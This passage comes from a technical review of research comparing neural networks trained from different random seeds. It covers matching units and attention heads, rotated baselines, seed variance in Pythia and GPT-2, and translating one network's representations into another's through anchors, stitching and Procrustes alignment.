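To look for such groups, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in another, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted a unit nearly as well as all 256 did. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units predicted a unit somewhat less accurately than the full set did. A clustering method then found small sets, such as four units in each network, that spanned similar subspaces. They concluded that the runs shared subspaces but spanned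 them with different individual units, much as networks A and C span the same plane with different axes.

This is a difference in grouping, which renumbering the units can't remove. But the evidence for shared subspaces comes from the first two layers. In the other three, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the codes differed or the fitting had failed. They also didn't compare their results with a rotated baseline, so it is unclear how many of their moderate correlations are meaningful.

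### Matching groups exactly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced the search for matching groups of units with a precise definition of a match. They represent each unit as a vector of its activations on all the test inputs. A set of units X in one network matches a set Y in the other if weighted sums of Y reproduce every unit in X, and weighted sums of X reproduce every unit in Y, with an error of at most a fraction ε of the length of that unit's vector. The next layer can then obtain the same information from either set.

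Wang and colleagues proved that there is always a single largest match, which contains all the others. One can find it by starting with all the units of both layers and repeatedly removing any unit that the other side cannot reproduce, until there are no more to remove. They also proved that every match is a union of "simple" matches, which cannot be broken down further. Networks A and B have two simple matches, each with one unit from each network. Networks A and C have only one, which needs both units from each network. The size of the simple matches therefore indicates how widely a shared code is spread across units.

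Researchers trained five copies each of several VGG and ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most convolutional layers the largest match was very small, and in deep networks almost empty. Layers near the input matched better, and so did layers near the output if the networks were accurate. Even in these layers, almost no single units or small groups matched. In one layer near the output, the simple matches contained roughly 85 to 110 units.

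This result is weaker support for the view that codes are relative than it looks, because the test is all or nothing. Suppose the other network can reproduce 80 per cent of the squared length of every unit's vector. The error is then √0.2, or about 45 per cent of the vector's length. At a tolerance of 30 per cent every unit fails and the largest match is empty, although the two layers share most of their content. Removing one unit also makes the remaining ones harder to reproduce. Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks had learned different codes or the measure was poor, and later results with graded scores favour the second explanation.

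### Where images lie within their category

Networks can also be compared without matching their units. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a nine-layer classifier on the same CIFAR-10 images in the same order, varying only the starting weights. Accuracy ranged from 84.4 to 85.9 per cent. For each layer, they calculated the distance between the activations for every pair of 1,000 test images (499,500 pairs) and measured how much of the variation in these distances two networks shared.

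Agreement was close in the first layers but fell with depth, to 44 per cent in the last layer. In a second design the lowest figure was 71 per cent, and in copies of the larger network AlexNet it was 62 per cent. Changing the starting weights made about as much difference as training on a separate set of photographs from the same categories.

The disagreement came mainly from the placement of individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category and compared only the distances between the averages, agreement in the last layer rose from 44 to 88 per cent. The distance between the average cat and dog activations is therefore similar in every run, but two particular cat photographs may be close together in one run and far apart in another. The training task explains this quite well, since it rewards a network for separating cats from dogs but not for arranging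 the cats in any particular way.

The figure of 44 per cent somewhat overstates the difference because it uses a distance based on correlation, which can change when a layer rotates. With straight-line distance, which rotation doesn't affect, the runs shared 74 per cent of the variation for individual images and 95 per cent for category averages. Neither renumbering the units nor rotating the layer can remove the remaining difference, although units with no effect on the output may account for part of it.

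Agreement between the runs in the last layer was highest after the first pass through the training data and then declined. From about the 50th of 350 passes, each network's representation was fairly stable and resembled its own later state more than the other networks. This fits the claim that early assignments constrain later ones, although the result concerns distances between images in each network's representation, not the roles of particular units.

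### The units that recur in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching units in five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through each copy and correlated each of the 98,304 feed-forward units in one copy with every feed-forward unit in all layers of the other four.

Their score has the random rotation built in. For a unit i,

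excess_i = average over the other models of (max_j ρ_ij − max_j ρ̃_ij)

Here ρ_ij is the correlation of unit i with unit j in the other model, and ρ̃_ij is the correlation of unit i with the jth of a set of random mixtures of that model's units, made by approximately rotating each layer. Gurnee and colleagues called a unit universal if its excess was above 0.5, and acknowledged that they had no principled reason for this threshold. A unit with a best correlation of 0.9 and a baseline of 0.45 has an excess of 0.45 and just misses it, while one with 0.65 and 0.1 passes.

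Only 1,253 units, or about 1.3 per cent, passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small. A unit that matched well in one of the other copies usually matched well in all of them, and its counterparts tended to be at a similar depth.

Most universal units had a clear interpretation. The most common kind, found mostly in the first two layers, responds to a single word or part of a word. Eighteen letters of the alphabet each have a universal unit that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other universal units respond to a comma in the previous token, particular positions in the text, plurals, negation, or subjects such as medicine or places in Canada.

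Some units are easier to understand from their effect than from what activates them. In the later layers, nearly all the universal units raise or lower the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. In all five copies, units that raise probabilities become common after halfway through the network, and units that lower them become common at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues also describe units that make the model more or less certain without much effect on how it ranks the next tokens, and units that effectively switch off an attention head.

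Universal units are usually inactive and occasionally respond very strongly, as expected of a unit devoted to one concept. The activations of other units typically follow a bell curve, as a mixture of many concepts would tend to produce. So the figure of 1.3 per cent doesn't mean that the runs shared only 1.3 per cent of their concepts, since a concept could be present in all five copies but mixed with different concepts in each. The thesis predicts this kind of mixing, but matching single units can't establish that the shared concepts exist.

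Later work has confirmed the main points. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal units appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80 per cent of them remained universal at later stages. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) found that units that respond selectively to one thing are more likely to have a counterpart in another network. This held in all twelve comparisons among four image networks and, more weakly, among three language models.

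### Whether larger networks match less

GPT-2 small had more than three times the share of universal units that GPT-2 medium had. Gurnee and colleagues mentioned that universality may decline with size, but left the question open because they had no larger models trained from several seeds. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small but had a share similar to GPT-2 medium's.

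Trends in a score that subtracts a baseline are also hard to interpret, because the baseline may change with model size. Shi, Han and colleagues showed this for CKA, a measure of relational structure, in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). They proved that the CKA expected when inputs are paired at random grows with the number of directions over which a layer's activations spread. In the LLaMA-1 family, correcting for chance turned a rising trend with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85).

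The same thing could happen with correlations between single units, although Shi and colleagues' proof does not cover them. Suppose a unit's best correlation is 0.8 in both a small and a large model, but the baseline rises from 0.25 to 0.35. The excess then falls from 0.55 to 0.45, and the unit no longer counts as universal even though its best match is just as close. So a falling share of universal units does not necessarily mean that larger networks are less alike.

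Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, directly studied how matching changes with network size, without subtracting a baseline. They compared models of similar size from different families, with up to about 30 billion weights for language models and 5 billion for image models, and counted two units as a match if each was the other's best partner. The number of matched units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many matched units, so the proportion of units that match is about 40 per cent of that in the smaller network.

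Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend, so the larger pool of candidates alone doesn't explain the growth. This comparison shows that training creates the matches, but it doesn't test whether the unit axes are special, as a comparison with rotated networks would. The models also came from different families, often with different training data, so the results don't isolate the effect of the seed.

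Dravid and colleagues explain the trend by competition for units. The most useful features each get a unit nearly to themselves and recur across models, while the rest share units in combinations that differ from one network to another. Both groups grow with network size, but the group that shares units grows faster. If this is right, the world strongly influences which concepts get their own unit, while chance has more influence on how the rest are combined.

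### Whether matches beat a random rotation

The most thorough comparison of image networks is by Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*. They trained pairs of ResNet and VGG classifiers from different seeds on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and aligned each layer in three ways. The strictest allowed only a reordering of the units, the second any rotation or reflection, and the third any linear map. They scored each alignment by the correlation between the aligned activations on held-out images.

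Rotation did almost as well as an arbitrary linear map, so distances and angles account for most of what two runs have in common. Reordering the units did less well. All three scores fell with depth, as agreement did in Mehrer and colleagues' networks. Kapoor and colleagues reported alignment above 0.5 in deeper layers, although the strictest score fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 in each network's worst layer. These scores still show far more agreement than the almost empty matches found in 2018.

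They then rotated one network's units at random and repeated the one-to-one matching. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the layers of each network:

| Network | CIFAR-100, original units | CIFAR-100, rotated | ImageNet, original units | ImageNet, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.25–0.75 | 0.22–0.69 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.25–0.83 | 0.24–0.83 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 |
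| VGG-16 | 0.28–0.77 | 0.24–0.66 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 |
| VGG-19 | 0.27–0.76 | 0.23–0.68 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 |

The original units nearly always matched better than the rotated ones, so separate runs tend towards the same axes. In one ImageNet layer the original score was about three times the rotated score. But the advantage was often modest, especially on CIFAR-100, and in one layer of ResNet-50 the rotated units did slightly better. Arbitrary axes can score nearly as high as 0.75 in one-to-one matching, so a score of 0.75 is not by itself strong evidence that single units recur. The early studies that reported correlations without a rotated baseline probably overstated how many units have true counterparts.

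In vision transformers (image networks built like language models), however, the original axes matched no better than random ones in any layer on the same test. Kapoor and colleagues interpret this to mean that convolutional networks settle on common axes and transformers don't. A simpler explanation is that they examined the vector that a vision transformer uses to collect information about the whole image, which belongs to the residual stream and so has no privileged basis. Gurnee and colleagues examined feed-forward units, which do have one, and found that a small share matched clearly better than rotated units did. The relevant difference may therefore be between parts of a transformer rather than between transformers and other networks.

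Matches also depend on the test images. On 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches and silhouettes, the early layers of two runs stayed about as similar as they were on ordinary photographs, but the later layers became less similar. This comparison allowed rotations of the activation space, so it doesn't track single units. Still, it suggests that units that respond alike to ordinary photographs may respond differently to unusual ones.

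### Why single units should match at all

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a mathematical reason for units to recur. Suppose the unit inputs of two ReLU networks are related by one linear map in one layer and by another in the next. A linear map can't create or remove the bends that ReLU units produce, so the bends must lie in the same places in both networks. Yamins and Nayebi proved that every unit used for the task in the first of these layers then has its own counterpart in the other network, up to scale. If solving the task requires using at least 60 of a layer's 100 units, at least 60 per cent of the units must match.

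On this account, a hard task fixes the axes of a network with few spare units. These conditions are hard to meet, because real training runs agree only approximately up to a linear map, and large networks have many spare units. Yamins and Nayebi extend the theorem to approximate agreement, but one-to-one scores as low as 0.2 indicate that real networks can be far from the ideal case.

Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the alignment between their training runs appeared within the first pass through the data, long before accuracy levelled off. In the Pythia language models, alignment peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens, although prediction kept improving up to 300 billion. This timing seems to count against the idea that hard tasks make networks alike. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the alignment to the statistics of the inputs and the architecture rather than to the final solution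 of the task.

But their timing results come from the score that allows rotations, and two runs can reach similar distances between representations early, while their unit axes are still changing. In GPT-2, the number of universal units kept growing after early training. So the data may fix much of the relational structure first, and some of the agreement between single units may come later.

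## Language models trained repeatedly from new starting points

Gurnee and colleagues compared five training runs of GPT-2 medium, and few language models have been trained even that many times. Developers usually train a language model only once because each run is expensive. The cost is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text. All Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so one run of the 12-billion-weight model costs about as much as 29 runs of the 410-million-weight model.

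Results from a single training run can be misleading. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight runs of models with 1.3 billion weights differed greatly in their benchmark scores, and large differences remained when only the starting weights varied. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) mostly reports one run per setting, but repeats its most important setting with three seeds. Across those seeds, the effect of synthetic pre-pretraining on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

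Existing sets of repeated runs trade model size against number of runs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained more than a thousand very small models. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues extended five of the smaller Pythia models to ten runs each. *DataDecide* (2025) covers models with up to about a billion weights. The Delphi models, which Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) use in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, have up to nearly 10 billion. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes ten runs of a model with 7 billion weights, but the checkpoints (copies saved during training) from those runs are not public.

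| Set of runs | Weights per model | Runs of each model |
|---|---|---|
| Bali and colleagues | 7 million to 124 million | 50, or 5 for the largest |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 14 million to 410 million | 10 |
| *DataDecide* | 4 million to 1 billion | 3 |
| *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* | 7 billion | 10 |
| Delphi, in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 3 |

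### Fifty runs of Pythia

Van der Wal and colleagues added 45 runs to the five existing ones. They trained no models larger than 410 million weights because they lacked the computing power. Each run processed 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps. The seed determined both the starting weights and how the documents were distributed over the training batches.

The runs developed in much the same way. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions began to rise around step 1,000 at every model size. The researchers also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict seven linguistic properties, such as part of speech, sentiment and topic, from a network's activations. The probes' scores rose steeply until about step 10,000 in all the runs and then mostly levelled off.

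Van der Wal and colleagues trained new probes for each run, and their results show that the runs learn the same information at about the same time. This is narrower than their conclusion that the representations stay similar across seeds. A probe trained separately on each run can find parts of speech equally well whether the runs store them along the same direction or different ones, so the results are compatible with the same concept being carried by different units in each run.

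The individual answers varied more than the accuracy did. To compare two runs, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two of the easier tests, κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two runs would agree by chance on 25 per cent of the questions, a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5 per cent. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that κ peaked early because all the models initially fell back on the same wrong answers, so the peak doesn't mean that the runs had learned the same things.

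They also measured how far the probes' directions turned between consecutive checkpoints. The angle was largest between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and fell to about 20 degrees by the end. This drop fits the later constraint that the thesis predicts, but it could also come from the learning rate, which the angle roughly followed. Smaller training steps would turn the directions less even if nothing constrained them.

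In two of the ten runs at 410 million weights, the loss suddenly jumped during training and the final accuracy was unusually low. The researchers summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their overall size and variance, and fitted a model that assigned every checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, but these two skipped a state and later returned to an earlier one. They left the usual path long before their accuracy dropped. These runs are better described as failures of training than as alternative solutions, so they provide little evidence about how arbitrary a successful code is.

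### Four phases of agreement

Accuracy and multiple-choice answers ignore most of what a language model outputs, which is a probability for every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared these probabilities directly. They took five runs of each PolyPythias size and calculated the average KL divergence between pairs of runs at many points in training. They found four phases:

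1. Until about step 16, the models give all tokens nearly equal probability, and agreement hardly changes.
2. From step 16 to step 256, the runs rapidly become more alike. They learn how common each token is, and predict common tokens almost regardless of context.
3. From step 256 to step 2,000, they rapidly become less alike as they begin to use context.
4. After step 2,000, the larger models slowly become more alike again.

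In the third phase, the runs diverge even though each one's predictions improve. Suppose that after some phrase the next word is "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time. At first, both runs give each word a probability of 0.1. Later, one gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.2, while the other does the reverse. Each run's average loss has fallen from 2.30 to 1.06, but the KL divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.44.

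The fourth phase begins around the time induction heads form, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training. However, the learning rate also peaks around step 2,000 and then declines, which could by itself reduce the differences between runs. The researchers acknowledge that the changing learning rate may affect their results. Moving the learning rate's peak to a different step could help separate the two explanations.

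Runs of the larger models converged again faster, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Untrained networks agree fairly closely because they all spread probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so this result doesn't mean the smallest models are as unreliable as untrained networks. One of the five runs at 410 million weights was one of the two failed runs, which if anything should have made the largest models look less alike.

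Runs agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they agreed less at the end of training than at the start. Word frequency in the training data plausibly explains much of this, since chance has more effect on what a run learns about a word when there are fewer examples of it.

The test used only 4,662 tokens of English text, but the later phases also appeared in repeated runs of BERT, which predicts missing words instead of the next one. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) extends the point about shared development with six runs each of a transformer and two other kinds of language model.

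### Matching attention heads

None of these results shows whether models from different runs have the same components. Bali and colleagues tested this for attention heads in 1,210 training runs, covering 26 configurations of small transformers. Of these, 24 combined two, four or eight layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward units, and with one of two training methods. They trained each of these 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and they trained each five times on 9 billion tokens.

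For every token in a text, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones. Written out for a whole prompt, these weights form a table, the head's attention pattern. This table has the same rows and columns in every run, so researchers can compare heads directly without fitting an alignment map. Bali and colleagues calculated a stability score for each head in one run:

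1. They compared its pattern with that of a head in the same layer of a second run, using the cosine similarity. This is the dot product of the two patterns divided by the product of their lengths, and is 1 if the patterns are identical.
2. They averaged the similarity over 100 prompts.
3. They repeated this for all the heads in that layer of the second run and kept the highest average.
4. They averaged these best matches over all the other runs.

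In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average score was about 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again in the last layers. In the models with 8 and 12 layers, the least stable layer was always near the middle. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Matching heads across all layers raised the scores slightly, but most of the best matches were still at the same depth.

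Some of the difference between layers may come from how the score is calculated. Heads in the first and last layers also resembled the other heads in their own layer, while those in the middle were the most distinct. If all the heads in a layer behave alike, each will closely match some head in another run even if it has no specific counterpart there. Several heads can also be matched to the same head. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline to correct for a similar problem, but this score doesn't include one. The middle layers may therefore be less unusual than the fall from 1.0 to 0.70 suggests.

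### Prompt length and weight decay

Stability fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in longer prompts. At least part of the fall is probably arithmetic, because short prompts make even very different heads look somewhat alike. If one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first, their patterns agree on the first two tokens, where there is little or no choice, and disagree on all the others. For a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is therefore 2/n, which is 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50.

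The researchers also compared two training methods, Adam and AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the rest of each update. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward units, with almost no effect on how well they predicted text. Layers whose heads had larger query weights (the weights that help determine where a head attends) also tended to be less stable. In models with four or more layers, the correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.96.

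This fits proofs by Braun and colleagues and Theiss and colleagues that a preference for small weights rules out many of the ways in which networks with the same behaviour can differ internally. But weight decay could also raise the score without making the heads' functions more similar, because smaller query weights tend to make a head spread its attention more evenly, and two nearly even patterns are similar whatever the heads do.

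### What the heads contribute

Bali and colleagues also switched off one head at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than the stable heads beside them. If this holds generally, some of the parts a model relies on most are the least likely to recur in another run. The evidence is thin, because the correlations were small and noisy, and each was calculated from only the 8, 12 or 16 heads in a single layer of a single run.

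A more basic limit is that the score compares only attention patterns, which determine which tokens a head reads from, and leaves out the separate weights that determine what it copies from them. Two heads that both attend to the previous word could get a perfect score even if one copies the word's meaning and the other copies whether it has a capital letter. The score can also be too low when two runs divide the same work differently among their heads. For example, one run might use a single head to track both subjects and verbs while another uses two, even though the two layers pass on the same information.

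The residual stream, to which all the heads add their results, was more stable than the heads in every configuration. Bali and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why runs with different attention patterns produce similar outputs. However, they measured the stream with CKA, which ignores rotations, but matched heads one by one, so a CKA of 0.9 is not on the same scale as a head score of 0.7. Shi and colleagues also showed that CKA can be well above zero by chance. The comparison therefore suggests that the stream is more stable but cannot establish by how much.

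### Attention added up over all heads

One way to avoid the problem of divided work is to add up the attention of all the heads before comparing runs, as Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) do in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. For each head, they multiply the attention a token receives by the size of what the head copies from it. They then average over the positions in the text and add up the heads, which gives a profile of how much attention each token in a document receives from the whole model.

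Among ten runs of Pythia with 410 million weights, the average rank correlation between two runs' profiles was 0.90. Over all five PolyPythias sizes the average was 0.82, so the smaller models' profiles were less similar. Among 67 models of different designs, trained by different organisations on different data, the average was still 0.76. The correlation was almost zero when the two profiles came from different documents, so the similarity doesn't reflect a general tendency such as attending to the start of a text.

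Maiorca and colleagues also calculated each head's share of the model's total attention. A model's shares were nearly the same whichever documents they used, with a correlation of 0.99, but between models of different architectures the correlation was only 0.37. The model thus largely determines how attention is divided among heads, even though the total depends largely on the text. The 0.37 correlation doesn't measure how much the division varies between seeds, which Bali and colleagues address.

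The total recurs for a mathematical reason. Maiorca and colleagues defined a token's influence as how strongly a small change to it would affect a model's outputs. They proved that each token has nearly the same share of influence in two sufficiently smooth models if the models' logits are nearly equal and remain so after a small change to any one token. The proof also assumes that predictions depend on the preceding token and that the influence of distant tokens fades. It applies to influence rather than attention, and the correlation between the two was 0.64 in the model where the researchers compared them most closely.

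The theorem does not restrict which heads carry the influence. Two runs that learn to predict the same text must come to depend on the same words, but their outputs do not determine how that dependence is divided among the heads. This matches the pattern in the proofs about hidden units and gives the claim of open assignment some support in real language models.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, found a similar regularity in four runs of a tiny two-layer transformer. They measured how the loss on each token varied with small changes to each of the model's 16 heads, and drew a map for each run in which tokens with similar results lie close together. The four maps had much the same overall shape, and the same kinds of token, such as numbers, spaces and the ends of words, appeared in the same regions. The maps also developed in a similar way during training,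 although some details differed.

### Runs that share their early training

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement by averaging the predictions of several runs. If the runs make different mistakes, the averaged prediction has a lower loss than a typical single run, and the difference is their measure of disagreement. This difference is zero if the runs give identical probabilities.

To find out when the disagreement arises, they trained small models that predict text one byte at a time and, like Frankle and colleagues, split them partway into copies that saw the remaining data in different orders. The share of disagreement lost, compared with fully independent runs, was approximately

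0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Sharing the first eighth of training removed about a third of the disagreement between the models, and sharing the first half removed about 63 per cent. If every part of training mattered equally, sharing the first eighth would have removed only an eighth. This is good evidence that early training constrains what the models later output, but it doesn't show that the same heads or units carry the same concepts.

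The experiment also suggests that a difference in either starting weights or data order is enough to produce almost all of the disagreement between runs. Pairs that shared only the first 0.5 per cent of training had the same starting weights, but according to the formula they disagreed just 8 per cent less than fully independent pairs. Pairs with different starting weights and the same data order disagreed nearly as much as pairs that differed in both.

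### Larger models

Nearly all these models are small by 2026 standards. The Delphi models are the largest for which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could compare several independent runs at each size. Disagreement between seeds fell by about half as the Delphi models grew from 447 million to 9.7 billion weights. It fell more slowly in the other sets of repeated runs, by roughly 30 per cent for every tenfold increase in weights. The larger Delphi models also trained on much more text, so the drop in their disagreement isn't due to size alone.

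As the models grew, total error fell faster than the disagreement between runs. The researchers estimate that disagreement between Delphi runs made up about 9 per cent of the avoidable error in the smallest models and 14 per cent in the largest. The exact shares are uncertain because nobody knows precisely how much of the error is unavoidable. If the trend is right, larger models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes is specific to the run.

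The same study includes a pair of models with 671 billion weights each, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, but these share their early training and so are not independent runs. For all these larger models, the study compares only outputs. The largest model in which Bali and colleagues compared heads has 124 million weights, about one-eightieth as many as the largest Delphi model. In their work, the least stable layers became less stable as the networks got deeper, while the outputs of different runs become more alike as models get larger. If both trends continue, different runs of large models will make increasingly similar predictions using less similar heads. The Delphi runs could be used to test this.

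## Translating one network's code into another's

Matching units one by one can fail even when two codes differ only by a rotation. Another approach is to fit a function that turns one network's activations into the other's. If a simple function fitted on some inputs also works on new ones, the two networks must share some relational structure. Philosophers and psychologists had earlier asked, about people, whether such structure is enough to identify a concept.

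### Matching concepts by their relations

*Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) compares two theories of what gives a concept its meaning. The concept of a dog gets its meaning from its connection to dogs in the world according to external grounding, and from its relations to other concepts, such as cat and loyal, according to the conceptual web theory. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the web theory makes shared concepts impossible, because no two people have exactly the same beliefs. Goldstone and Rogosky replied that two people's concepts only have to correspond, by playing equivalent roles in the two webs.

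They demonstrated this with an algorithm called ABSURDIST, which can find matches using only the distances between concepts within each of two systems. For every concept a in one system and x in the other, it keeps a number C(a, x) between 0 and 1 that measures how well the two match. All these numbers start near 0.5. In each round, C(a, x) rises if the following quantity is positive and falls if it is negative:

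N(a, x) = αE(a, x) + βR(a, x) − χI(a, x)

E is outside evidence that a and x match, such as a shared name, and I is the average strength of rival matches involving a or x. R is the evidence from relations. If both systems have n concepts,

R(a, x) = Σ exp(−|D(a, b) − D(x, y)|) C(b, y) / (n − 1)

Here D is distance, and the sum runs over all other concepts b and y. A pair (b, y) supports matching a with x if a is about as far from b as x is from y, and it counts more once b and y match well. For example, as "cat" begins to match the German "Katze", the distance from "dog" to "cat" becomes better evidence for matching "dog" with "Hund".

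To test the algorithm, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points on a plane, copied them with small random displacements, and ran ABSURDIST without outside evidence. With displacements of 0.3 per cent, it matched every point correctly in fewer than half the trials with three points, 74 per cent with five and 92 per cent with 15. A larger system offers more chances for error, but it also has more relations to help identify each concept. But doubling the displacements cut the success rate to 17 per cent with 15 points, so the algorithm tolerates only small differences between systems.

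With the larger displacements, the algorithm matched 31 per cent of the points in 15-point systems. Giving it one correct pair at the start raised this well above 35.6 per cent, the most it could have reached if the hint had helped only that pair. Combining outside evidence with relations also worked better than using either alone. Researchers who translate between neural networks usually supply many such hints, in the form of inputs that both networks have processed.

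### Describing an input by its anchors

The anchor method, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, turns relations into a new code. One chooses k reference inputs, or anchors, a₁ to a_k. If e(x) is a network's activation vector for input x, the method replaces it with

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_k)))

where cos is the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.

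Suppose cat and car are the anchors in the three networks A, B and C. The dot product of dog with cat is 11, and with car it is 3. The dog vector has length √13, and each anchor has length √10. Dividing each dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths gives 11/√130 = 0.965 and 3/√130 = 0.263, so dog becomes (0.965, 0.263) in all three networks. Cat becomes (1, 0) and car becomes (0, 1). A later part of the network trained on these descriptions in A can therefore use the ones from B or C without further training.

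Describing items by their similarity to a shared set of anchors gives exactly the same result in two networks only if their codes differ by a transformation that preserves angles, such as a rotation, a reflection or a uniform change of scale. Moschella and colleagues assumed that training runs differ in roughly this way, and tested this on two sets of word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different text. They described about 20,000 words by their similarity to 300 anchor words. Before the conversion, a word's vector in one set was never near its counterpart in the other. Afterwards, the counterpart was usually the nearest vector. But the neighbourhood overlap scores imply that, on average, only five or six of a word's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both sets.

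### Joining an encoder to another network's decoder

A stricter test, called model stitching, joins the front half of one network to the back half of another. The front half, or encoder, turns an input into a code, and the back half, or decoder, turns the code into an output. The anchor method joins the halves without an extra layer. Earlier researchers had trained one to connect them, which left it unclear how much that layer contributed to the result.

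Moschella and colleagues trained networks with five seeds to compress and reconstruct pictures, then combined encoders and decoders from different runs. With ordinary codes, the average reconstruction error was 1.58 when both halves came from the same run and 100.56 when they came from different runs. With anchor descriptions, the errors were 2.78 and 8.16. Anchor descriptions therefore removed most of the incompatibility, but the mixed networks still had about three times the error of the unmixed ones. The networks tested with anchor descriptions had used them throughout training, which may have made their codes more compatible than those of ordinary runs.

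The method also worked on encoders that other developers had trained without it, though less well. One classifier learned to sort photographs into 20 groups using the anchor descriptions of a vision transformer. It scored 92 with that transformer as its encoder, 81 and 84 with two other vision transformers, and 77 with a convolutional network. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the score fell from 79 with the original encoder to between 31 and 48 with the others. Fine distinctions depend on details of the code that the networks do not share or that the anchor descriptions lose.

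### Fitting a rotation directly

*Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) used the anchors to fit a map from one network's activations directly to another's. The second network's original decoder could then process the mapped activations, which removed the need for a decoder trained on anchor descriptions.

One of their methods, Procrustes analysis, finds the best rotation or reflection. Let X and Y be tables with one row per anchor, containing its activations in each network. Procrustes analysis looks for the orthogonal matrix R that makes XR as close as possible to Y, measured by the sum of squared differences. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes and another rotation or reflection:

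XᵀY = UΣVᵀ

R = UVᵀ

The formula keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch Σ. Fitted on cat and car, it recovers the 45-degree rotation from network A to network C. This rotation also moves dog, which was not used in the fit, from (3, 2) to its correct position in C, (0.71, 3.54).

Maiorca and colleagues combined encoders and classifiers from networks of several designs. The table compares their results with those of the anchor method (1 is a perfect score):

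| Task | Original encoder | Another encoder, no translation | Anchor method | Affine map | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Types of question | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

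An affine map, which is any linear map plus a shift, has far more freedom than a rotation, yet it did no better overall. This suggests that the networks' codes have nearly the same angles. However, before fitting the rotation, Maiorca and colleagues shifted and rescaled each coordinate to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so the complete translation also stretched each coordinate separately.

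A classifier also tests only the parts of the code that it uses, mainly where each category lies. Mehrer and colleagues found that representations of individual images are much less consistent across runs, so two codes can differ considerably and still get a high stitching score.

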